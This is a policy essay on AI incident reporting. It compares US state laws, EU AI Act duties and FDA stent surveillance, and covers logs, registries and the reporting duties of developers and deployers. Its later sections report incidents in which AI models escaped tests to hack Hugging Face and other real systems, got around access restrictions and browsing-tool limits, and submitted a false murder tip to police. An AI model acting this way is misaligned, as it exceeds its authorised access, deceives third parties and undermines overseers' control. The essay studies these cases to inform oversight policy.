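Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw incident counts: growing use, uneven reporting, inconsistent descriptions of complex incidents, and the risk that analysts will treat missing data as evidence that no harm occurred.

To make the descriptions consistent, they propose starting with a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For stents, the question could be "Among patients that received a Cypher stent more than a year ago, how many definite or probable clots occur per year?" Analysts then estimate harm and use separately, say how good the evidence is, and give no answer if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

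They compare trends instead of totals, reasoning that a stable reporting bias cancels out. If a database captures 5% of cases in both years, a doubled count means the harm has doubled. But if publicity raises the share to 10%, the count doubles even if the harm stays the same. News reports and lawsuits about suicides after chatbot use could easily have had that effect.

Their own example shows how much the result depends on what is counted. They set out to count the conversations in which an American user sought support over suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But they estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Presumably almost all of these came from three entries that described many people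 at once, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was therefore sixfold if entries are counted, but at least 5,000-fold if estimated cases are. Three of the 12 entries were reports of safety tests, which fit the question poorly because the testers were presumably not seeking support for themselves.

Finally, the method assigns each question to a category. Harm is "escalating" if harm per use is rising while use is steady or growing, and "receding" if harm per use is falling and use is not growing. It is "concentrating" if use is falling but harm per use is not, and "mitigating" if use is growing while harm per use is steady or falling. The label "mitigating" can mislead, because total harm may still be rising. For example, if use triples and harm per use falls by a third, total harm doubles.

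Other schemes classify the incidents themselves. Sidhu and colleagues describe Goals, Methods, and Failures, which records what a system was for, which technology it used and how it failed. It marks each label as "known" or "potential", the closest equivalent in these schemes to the consortium's grades. Another scheme, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, sorts incidents by the harm they caused. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all its entries.

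Sidhu and colleagues think that several classification schemes can coexist because people use them to answer different questions, but that conflicting definitions cause problems. That seems right, provided the incident record contains enough detail to be sorted in more than one way. They also warn that categories tied to a technology go out of date. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme that predates today's language models. The following fields would cover most of what the stent definitions and the AI proposals require.

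| Field | Stent record | AI record |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Clot, heart attack or death | What the model did, and separately what harm followed |
| Evidence | Definite or probable, with the reasons | A similar grade for the model's action and for its link to the harm |
| Dates | Implantation and event | First use, event and discovery |
| Product | Manufacturer, model, size and lot | Developer, model version and any fine-tuning |
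| Setup | Anti-clotting drugs at the time | System prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards at the time |
| Setting | Hospital and type of patient | Deployer, country, purpose, and whether the use was internal |
| People affected | The patient | Number harmed, and whether they were users or bystanders |
| Repetition | Earlier clots in the same patient | Number of occurrences in the record, and links to similar cases |
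| Exposure | Patients with that stent, and for how long | Amount of use of that version over the same period |

Some of these fields will be hard to fill. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a deployer may not be able to see everything a user gave the model, and that keeping detailed logs threatens users' privacy even if a company removes their names. A record of a suicide might need to include months of intimate conversation to establish what the chatbot did. An events committee could read the full file in confidence and pass on only its grade and the product details, much as a stent registry can record a confirmed clot without publishing the patient's X-rays.

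## What AI incident laws require now

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's requirement and the EU's requirement for general-purpose models already apply, while New York's and Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027. In May 2026, shortly before Illinois passed its law, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no such laws outside the EU, California and New York.

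### Three states with nearly the same law

California's SB 53 came first, and the other two states copied most of it. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and define a reportable incident in almost the same words. A developer in California must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal website. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

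New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe so. A developer that spent a month investigating a strong suspicion could argue that the period began only with its final determination, although that reading would make the second condition pointless. The governor signed this version in March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

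The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids the ambiguity by starting the 72 hours when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief. The report goes to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Act delays its requirements for a published safety framework and yearly independent audits until 2028, but its section on incident reports has no such delay. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), could be read as applying the 2028 date to incident reports too.

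The fines are small for the large companies that face them. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In all three states, the fines apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents but does not face these fines if it fails to.

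### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has one set of reporting rules for the most capable general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire.

The rules for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A Code of Practice sets out how to comply, and the deadline depends on the harm:

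- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta declined, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission expected signatories to follow the Code from August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million in California. But a high maximum has little effect if regulators don't impose fines. The FDA could withdraw approval of a stent, yet by 2014 it had never even issued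 a warning letter over a neglected post-approval study.

For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets similar deadlines of two, ten and 15 days. The reports go to national authorities, and both providers and deployers have duties. Article 72 adds a duty to monitor the system after release. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

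| Law | Applies from | Report goes to | Deadline | Public information about incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Anonymised yearly summary to lawmakers from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Anonymised yearly summary to lawmakers from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
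| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027 | Emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Anonymised yearly summary to lawmakers by 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, general-purpose models | August 2025, enforcement a year later | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code | No duty to publish reports | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU, high-risk systems | August 2026, with a proposed delay | National authorities | 2 to 15 days | No duty to publish reports | Set by member states |

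### A theft in March

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code discovers on 1 March 2027 that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights. On 20 March it learns that the thief used the model in an attack that killed a person.

The European AI Office should receive a report of the theft by 6 March and of the death by 30 March. California, New York and Illinois would receive no report at first, because their laws cover stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The 24-hour rule would not change this, since it applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. After the death, New York and Illinois would receive their reports by 23 March and California by 4 April. If the theft never led to anyone being hurt, the three states might never receive a report.

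In this case the definition of an incident matters more than New York's short deadline. A state would get a warning 19 days earlier by counting the theft itself as an incident, but only 12 days earlier by cutting California's deadline to 72 hours.

Short deadlines also mean the first report will often be little more than a guess. Under the state laws, a developer may file an amended report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. Signatories of the EU's Code must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports must include the chain of events, the root cause, any related patterns found in monitoring and the measures taken or recommended. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's draft template for high-risk systems also requires identifying details about the product, including its software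 version. The American laws do not require the version.

### Who reads the reports

Developers and the public can file reports with California's office through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state offices can pass reports to other parts of government. But none of the three laws lets an office order a study of the incident, make the developer change the model, or take the model off the market. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report or breaks its own published safety framework.

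The European Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can also demand information and access to the model for testing. Kodama and Chen point out that companies that haven't signed the Code may face more of these demands.

The public will see very little of what companies report. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the copies sent to California's legislators and governor may be redacted. The yearly summaries must be anonymised and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that only a few companies currently meet the thresholds. If five companies had two incidents between them, readers could probably guess which company was involved from a few details,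 so an office that takes anonymity seriously may publish little more than the number of incidents.

In Europe, incident reports on general-purpose models and on high-risk systems go to different bodies. Mengesha and colleagues found that no one has a mandate to combine the reports or share them publicly. If a flaw in one model caused problems in both a hiring system and a chatbot, each authority might see only part of the pattern.

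The FDA, by contrast, publishes reports about individual devices. These reports can't show how often a problem occurs, but they let outsiders notice that a particular product may have one. Outsiders used published trials to raise the alarm about late stent clots and about paclitaxel devices in the leg. They will not be able to do the same with AI incident reports that only officials can read.

### Is any of this more than incident reporting?

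Incident-reporting duties begin only when a developer learns of harm or a near miss. Three other duties apply even when nothing has gone wrong. The table compares each duty with its closest equivalent for stents.

| Duty | Nearest equivalent for stents | Collects information without a known incident? |
|---|---|---|
| State incident reports | Incident report | No |
| EU serious-incident reports | Incident report with required follow-up | No |
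| State summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Regular report to the FDA | Yes, but about the developer's risk assessments |
| Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | FDA inspections of manufacturers and yearly audits by EU notified bodies | Yes, but about whether the developer follows the rules |
| EU monitoring after release | Post-approval study | Yes, about how the product performs in use |

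The EU's monitoring duties come closest to a post-approval study. Article 72 applies to high-risk systems, and Measure 3.5 of the Code applies to general-purpose models. Both require the company to collect and analyse data from real use, whether or not anyone has reported harm. This closes a gap in the reporting laws, which cover only incidents the developer knows about, so a developer that never examines how people use its model could have nothing to report.

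But the resemblance is limited. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 nor the Code specifies how companies should analyse the data they collect. One company could read its users' complaints, while another could check a random sample of 100,000 conversations a month and compare the rate of harmful replies between versions. Both companies would be monitoring, but only the second could tell whether a new version was worse. An FDA order for a post-approval study specifies much more. The EU's monitoring duties for AI are closer to its rules for stents, which require clinical follow-up but set no minimum number of patients.

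A frontier developer's duty to monitor its models comes mainly from a code it chose to sign. Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which requires post-market monitoring, covers a general-purpose model only if someone uses it in a high-risk system, and the rules for those systems may take effect later than planned.

No law creates anything like a registry. New York and Illinois will publish a list of large developers that have filed statements about their ownership, but it will contain nothing about the people who use the developers' models.

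### What the laws have produced so far

California's law has applied for eleven months, but the state has not yet had to publish any figures. The first summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, the public cannot tell whether developers have filed no reports, a few or many. Even a published total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers missed incidents, or that the incidents fell outside the definition.

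At least one serious incident fell outside SB 53. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply and that its author, state senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. The law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, a cyberattack only if its scale is catastrophic, and deception of the developer only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

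OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law. It may have had tactical reasons, such as subjecting its competitors to the same rules, but the current definition is hard to defend as broad enough when the developer involved in the incident wants a stricter law.

OpenAI's compliance with other parts of the law is also in dispute. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says the company failed to publish risk assessments it had promised for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation doesn't involve a missing incident report, but California law requires developers to keep the promises in their own frameworks, so the case could show whether the state is willing to seek a fine.

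### What public databases can and cannot show

Volunteers and international bodies have kept lists of AI incidents for years without any legal power. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more reports. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches reputable news media for incidents. The AIAAIC Repository also takes submissions from the public and includes events that only might have caused harm.

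These databases are broad and open, which makes them more useful to outsiders than confidential state files. But they depend heavily on the news. Mengesha and colleagues warn that they contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms. Such a database would probably have missed late stent clots, since a single heart attack a year after a routine procedure is not newsworthy.

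Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, searched the AI Incident Database for evidence that companies carry out duties like those in the EU's AI Act when their systems fail. They started with 1,365 records, kept incidents from 2020 to 2026, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases that did not fit, which left 480. They then searched the reports automatically for signs that the companies had followed nine provisions from the AI Act, the EU's data-protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk.

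The results look damning. In 77.1% of incidents, the researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Among incidents serious enough for Article 73, 82.9% showed no sign of a formal report. (The paper calls 77.1% the highest rate for any provision, which its own figure for Article 73 contradicts.)

These figures are weak evidence of whether companies obey the law, because Articles 72 and 73 were not due to apply until August 2026, after the study appeared. The researchers used the Act as a benchmark, and they accept that their coding is no substitute for a legal judgment. They also relied on news stories, and journalists would seldom have known about confidential reports. Even if every company had filed on time, the researchers would still have found little evidence of reporting.

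In the study, 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring counted as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders discovered. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may help companies comply. They caution that the company-detected group is small, that its companies may be better run in general, and that problems a company finds and fixes quietly may never reach the database.

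A more basic problem is that the test for Article 72 included how the incident was detected, so an incident that a company found through its own monitoring would tend to pass a test of whether the company was monitoring. Much of the gap between 87.5% and 5.3% may come from this overlap, so the gap is weak evidence that monitoring improves anything else.

The study does give a rough indication of what happens once a failure becomes public. In 57.5% of incidents, the reports described a recall, suspension or removal, usually after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. The keyword search will have misclassified some stories, but the figure suggests that companies often can withdraw a faulty AI system.

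### Bills in Congress

No general federal law requires AI developers to report incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed in June 2026, would set a seven-day deadline for reports. Three larger proposals were also before Congress in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department could stop the release of a dangerous model. None had become law by 4 December.

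The proposals differ in how much control they would give that regulator. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders.

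The MONITOR Act would change the most when judged against the stent precedent. The FDA could order Cordis and Abbott to follow thousands of patients because neither company could sell a stent without the agency's approval. No American AI regulator has that power today. A regulator that approved models could attach similar conditions, such as a study of a fixed size with a comparison group. Like the FDA, it would have difficulty enforcing those conditions once customers depended on the product.

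A federal reporting law could leave California and Illinois unaware of incidents that they now expect to hear about. Those two states and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own, though Illinois would accept only a rule that also requires independent audits. New York would still receive copies of the federal reports, but the laws of California and Illinois do not require copies.

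A December 2025 executive order aims to limit state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. KPMG says it is not yet clear whether the order will affect these three state laws.

### How narrow should the rules be?

The American laws cover few companies and even fewer events, partly by design. Opponents of the Illinois law still argue that it will harm innovation, according to *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* (Reed, 2026). That objection carries more weight against audits and published frameworks, which cost money every year, than against incident reports. A developer has to write a report only after an incident, and filling in a short form is a small burden for a company dealing with a mass-casualty incident.

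The better argument for narrow rules is that broad ones could send a regulator more reports than it can handle. Suppose a developer's service handles a billion conversations a week, and the law makes one in a million reportable. The regulator would receive 1,000 reports a week. If each took an hour to read, the regulator would need about 30 full-time staff. If one conversation in 10,000 were reportable, it would need about 3,000 staff. Sidhu and colleagues also expect broader rules to increase the burden on companies and authorities, particularly if people have to review each report.

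The FDA received 4.4 million device reports in just over three years, but it still considers such reports inadequate for finding problems. More reports of the same kind would not necessarily have revealed the late clots in patients with drug-eluting stents any sooner.

Confidentiality is also defensible. A report may explain exactly how someone got past a model's safeguards, and publishing it would help others do the same. Developers may also be more candid if they know that their reports will not reach the press or competitors.

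Supporters of broader reporting reply that some harms look insignificant one at a time but are serious in total. Sidhu and colleagues give this as one reason some researchers want companies to report every incident, including near misses. The late clots were one such harm, and the American thresholds would miss an equivalent in AI. Mengesha and colleagues similarly criticize the EU's definition, which is much broader but still leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

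Neither argument requires a full report on every minor event. A regulator could demand detailed reports of deaths, serious injuries and major escapes from control, and accept counts of lesser problems. In the example above, the company that produced 100,000 reportable conversations a week could file a quarterly table of counts by type of harm and model version, with the total number of conversations. The table would take far less work to read than 1.3 million separate reports, and would be more informative because it would give a rate.

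The case for secrecy is also stronger for some parts of a report than for others. The wording that defeated a safeguard should stay confidential for as long as it works. The model's name and the kind of harm rarely need the same protection, and outside researchers would need both to notice a pattern.

New York could move toward requiring regular figures on use without a new statute. Its law lets the state office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency, including information about what happened after an incident. A developer might well challenge a rule requiring regular figures on use because the law's examples are much narrower, but the law's wording does not limit the office to those examples.

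## Who sees the harm and who must report it

A company can report only the harm it learns about, and Cordis did not treat patients. When a Cypher stent clotted, a hospital doctor had to diagnose the clot and connect it with the stent, and then someone had to combine that case with others. The SCAAR registry combined the cases in Sweden, while in the United States this depended largely on hospitals and manufacturers passing reports along.

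### Makers, hospitals and doctors

The FDA's medical device reporting rule gives manufacturers the widest duty and individual doctors none.

| | Death | Serious injury | Dangerous malfunction, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA |
| Hospital | Must tell the FDA and the manufacturer | Must tell the manufacturer | May report |
| Individual doctor | May report | May report | May report |

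Suppose a man survives a heart attack 14 months after receiving a stent. If the hospital's staff have information that reasonably suggests the stent contributed, the hospital has ten working days to tell the manufacturer, which must then tell the FDA. The hospital has to tell the FDA directly only if a patient dies or if it does not know who made the stent. This helps explain why almost all the FDA's reports come from industry. If the man mentions his heart attack only to a doctor in private practice, that doctor does not have to tell anyone, because the rule exempts doctors' offices.

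Cases drop out at every step. If doctors suspect the stent in half of all late clots, hospitals report half of those, and manufacturers pass on nine in ten, the FDA hears of 22 or 23 of every 100 late clots.

Congress removed one reason for hospitals and doctors not to report. A report from either generally cannot be used as evidence in a private lawsuit unless whoever made it knew it was false. Manufacturers lack that protection, although they may state that a report is not an admission that the device caused the injury.

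Doctors also decided who received the stents, and the FDA had little say in that. In January 2007 the FDA explained that it regulates how companies make, label and promote devices, but not how individual doctors use them. It could still act if the safety of any use became a public health concern. It could therefore ask its panel to review off-label use, but it could not forbid a cardiologist to put a Cypher stent in an unapproved place. (In 2022 Congress let the FDA ban a device for one particular use, after a court had struck down its attempt to do so with electric-shock devices.)

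An AI developer has more control over how its product is used than Cordis had. It can close a customer's account or make the model refuse certain requests, but only while the model runs on computers the developer controls.

### One injury, three arrangements

A man with weak kidneys asks an AI model whether he can take ibuprofen every day for back pain, and it tells him he can. Seven weeks later he is in hospital with kidney failure. The doctor asks what he has been taking and writes down ibuprofen, but does not ask who recommended it.

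If he used the developer's own chatbot, one company should have records of the conversation, the account, the model version and the safeguards in force that day, and it can correct the model for all its users at once. But it will not know he is ill unless he or someone close to him says so. Sidhu and colleagues describe the automatic checks that developers run: filters that screen messages as they pass, slower classifiers that look again at flagged conversations, and periodic reviews of stored logs. These checks might well catch the bad advice, but they would not show that he had followed it.

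Now suppose he asked an assistant on a pharmacy chain's website, which sends each question to the developer's model through a programming interface (API). The pharmacy wrote the system prompt and may know his name, his prescriptions and what he bought. The developer receives the text but may know only that it came from the pharmacy's account. If the pharmacy requested the model by a name that always points to the latest version, only the developer can tell which version answered him. The pharmacy can switch off its assistant, and the developer can change the model, which would also protect other firms' customers. If a third company built the assistant, it may hold another part of the record.

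Finally, the developer may have published the model's weights, and the man may run a copy on his laptop. Any record of the conversation stays on the laptop, and the developer does not know he exists. The version can be easier to establish than with the pharmacy, because a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) identifies the file exactly. But people often run copies that somebody else has compressed or retrained, and those have different checksums. The developer can publish corrected weights but cannot replace the copies people already have, just as Cordis could not change a stent already implanted.

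| | Developer's chatbot | Pharmacy's assistant | Copy on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the conversation? | Developer | Pharmacy, and the developer while it keeps logs | The user, if anyone |
| Who learns of the injury? | Hospital | Hospital, perhaps later the pharmacy | Hospital |
| Who can identify the version? | Developer | Developer, and the pharmacy if it recorded the exact version | Anyone with the file, unless somebody has altered it |
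| Who can fix the fault? | Developer, for all users | Developer for everyone, pharmacy for its own customers | Each user, by replacing the copy |

In every case the hospital learns of the injury first, and it has the least reason to suspect an AI model.

### Logs that disappear

In 2025 OpenAI normally deleted API logs after 30 days, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep none. Under a 30-day limit, the developer's copy of the ibuprofen conversation would have been deleted nearly three weeks before the man reached hospital.

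The EU's AI Act sets a longer minimum for high-risk systems, requiring providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would be long enough for the ibuprofen case, but not for a harm that takes as long to appear as a very late clot.

Keeping logs for six months can be too short even for a company searching its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems. The scan had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, staff noticed the gap and found a fourth break-in, from January.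 If the company had deleted its logs after six months, the records of that break-in would already have been gone.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. A developer can evidently search its logs on a scale that no hospital could match with paper files, but only if it has kept them and knows what to look for.

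Keeping every conversation for years would also create a large store of medical and personal information that someone could steal. A company could instead delete the text after some months and keep a short technical record of the date, model version, system prompt and safeguards for longer. If a complaint arrived before the text was deleted, the company could preserve the full conversation. The technical record alone would not show what the model told the man, but he may still have his own copy of the chat, and the two together could establish which version gave the advice.

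### What one company must tell another

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it must take over the provider's duty to report. Even without an incident, a deployer that has reason to think a system is dangerous must report the danger and stop using the system. These duties are similar to an American hospital's duty to tell the manufacturer about an injury, but stronger in one respect, because hospitals need not report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

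These rules would probably not cover the pharmacy's assistant unless the law classed it as a medical device. The "provider" in Article 26 is the provider of the whole system, which may be the firm that built the assistant. A report could therefore stop at that firm even if the fault lay in the underlying model. The EU's Code of Practice partly closes this gap, because the model developers that signed it are supposed to tell other companies and users how to report incidents to them.

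Contracts can make harm easier or harder to investigate and report. When a business uses a model through an API, the developer commonly handles the data on the customer's behalf, and European data-protection law then generally allows it to use that data only as the customer instructs. To investigate the ibuprofen advice, the developer might need the pharmacy's permission to read the conversation. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will share. Other businesses can set their own terms, including confidentiality clauses that discourage a customer from telling anyone about a fault.

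The fear of being sued discourages both companies from reporting. If the pharmacy writes to the developer that its assistant gave a customer dangerous advice, the customer's lawyers may later read the letter in court. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is fair to the injured man, but a company that has already deleted its logs has less to hand over. Stricter liability could therefore lead companies to keep fewer records, unless the law also sets a minimum time for keeping them.

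### A tip to the Philadelphia police

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting a form.

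Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". A reporting deadline would have made little difference, because nearly 90% of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Even if New York's 72-hour limit had covered a false form that injured nobody, the police would have been told only six days sooner.

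According to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it. It was marked as spam, and the police confirmed that it had never been forwarded. Nothing in the message showed that a machine had written it. Anthropic had a log of the model's actions but had not noticed the tip. The police were not Anthropic's customers and had not chosen to use Claude, so no contract or complaints button would have helped them. Stent registries rarely have to track harm to outsiders like this, because the person a stent harms is nearly always the patient who received it.

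Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which made the tip public, groups it with several other kinds of behaviour. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic told each agency, briefed the White House, and said the cases had minimal impact.

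That seems right for the Philadelphia tip, though partly by luck. The tip went to spam, which officials did not explain. If it had reached a detective, it could have wasted an investigator's time or raised a family's hopes. The other cases are harder to judge because Anthropic did not name the organisations. It said that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. Those are good reasons, but they leave the public to take the company's word for how little harm was done, which an official body that knew the names could have checked.

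Organisations that test a model may see the harm before its developer does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Much like a deployer, AISI was running a model that another organisation had built. It published its own report on 4 August, 80 days before Anthropic's assessment.

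All four break-ins happened in tests built by one outside partner, and Claude had been told it had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two organisations had left the test environment connected. Presumably each thought the other had disconnected it.

### Does the split between companies defeat the comparison?

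Sceptics can argue that the stent model needs a manufacturer whose product stays the same and a hospital that can identify its patients. An AI model may reach the public through several companies, each holding a different part of the evidence. A rule that puts most of the reporting duty on the developer would then rely on a company that may not know who used its model or what happened to them.

But stent makers could not observe what happened to patients either. Cordis had no list of the people who received its stents. A patient's risk also depended on clopidogrel, which another company made, on how long the doctor prescribed it, and on whether the patient took it. Even the FDA had to divide the work, because a drug-eluting stent legally combines a drug and a device. According to its 2008 draft guidance, the device centre took the lead, with substantial help from the drug centre. The system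 worked as well as it did because the law, and in Sweden a registry, moved information between people who each had part of it. An AI developer with its own chatbot starts with far more information than Cordis had, because it has a record of what the chatbot did.

The reply is persuasive for models that run on a developer's computers or through its API. It is less persuasive for a copy on someone's laptop, because there may be no company between the developer and the user to pass on the information. A law could put the duty on firms that offer open-weight models to the public, but it would not be sensible to put it on a person using one at home.

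A bigger difficulty than the number of companies is that doctors usually cannot tell from an injury whether an AI model contributed to it. When a stent clots, the cardiologist can see the stent on the X-ray, with the clot inside it, and stent makers relied on doctors to recognise their product this way. Kidney failure caused by bad advice looks the same whether the advice came from a chatbot, a neighbour or the back of the packet, so somebody has to ask the patient where it came from.

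### Who else could report

Requiring both developers and deployers to report would copy the hospital rule most directly. The pharmacy would report the injury with whatever it knew about the customer, the developer would add the model version, and a shared case number would keep the regulator from counting the injury twice. The risk is that each company leaves the work to the other, as may have happened with the test environment. A law can reduce that risk by requiring one company to file first and the other to answer its questions.

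Users and bystanders see harm that neither company can see. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators uncovered 95% of the incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied, though companies' own discoveries often stay out of public databases. Sidhu and colleagues cite a more useful figure from a study of generative AI cloud services, where people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Most of those incidents were probably technical faults rather than injuries, and injuries should be harder for software to detect.

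Professionals could report too. A hospital could ask patients with certain injuries whether they had followed an AI model's advice, and record the model's name and the date. This would be more reasonable for poisonings, self-harm and medication errors than for minor injuries, because staff already ask what led up to those events. The experience with stents gives little reason to rely on voluntary reporting alone, since doctors could always report problems to the FDA but seldom did. Requiring hospitals to report, at first only for deaths, would probably produce better data than inviting every doctor to report.

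Companies and individuals might also report more if doing so were safer. Aviation has the best-known scheme for protecting people who report. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

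An AI version could spare a company a fine for a near miss that it reported promptly. It could also keep the report out of private lawsuits, as Congress did for hospitals, while still letting the injured man use the chat logs as evidence. State incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, so journalists cannot request them, but they may still be used in court. In Philadelphia, a company published an incident that no state law required it to report, and was publicly criticized for the delay. The criticism was fair, but a competitor could conclude that it is better not to look for incidents, so some protection seems worth having.

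No-blame reporting cannot help when a company knows about a serious harm and wants to hide it, so someone inside must be able to speak up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended protecting whistleblowers and giving legal safe harbours to outsiders who test models. SB 53 then barred frontier developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks and warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. These protections would not cover a worker at the pharmacy or at an outside testing firm. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers people who work for contractors and suppliers. Neither law would have revealed the Philadelphia tip any sooner if, as it appears, nobody at Anthropic knew about it for 72 days.

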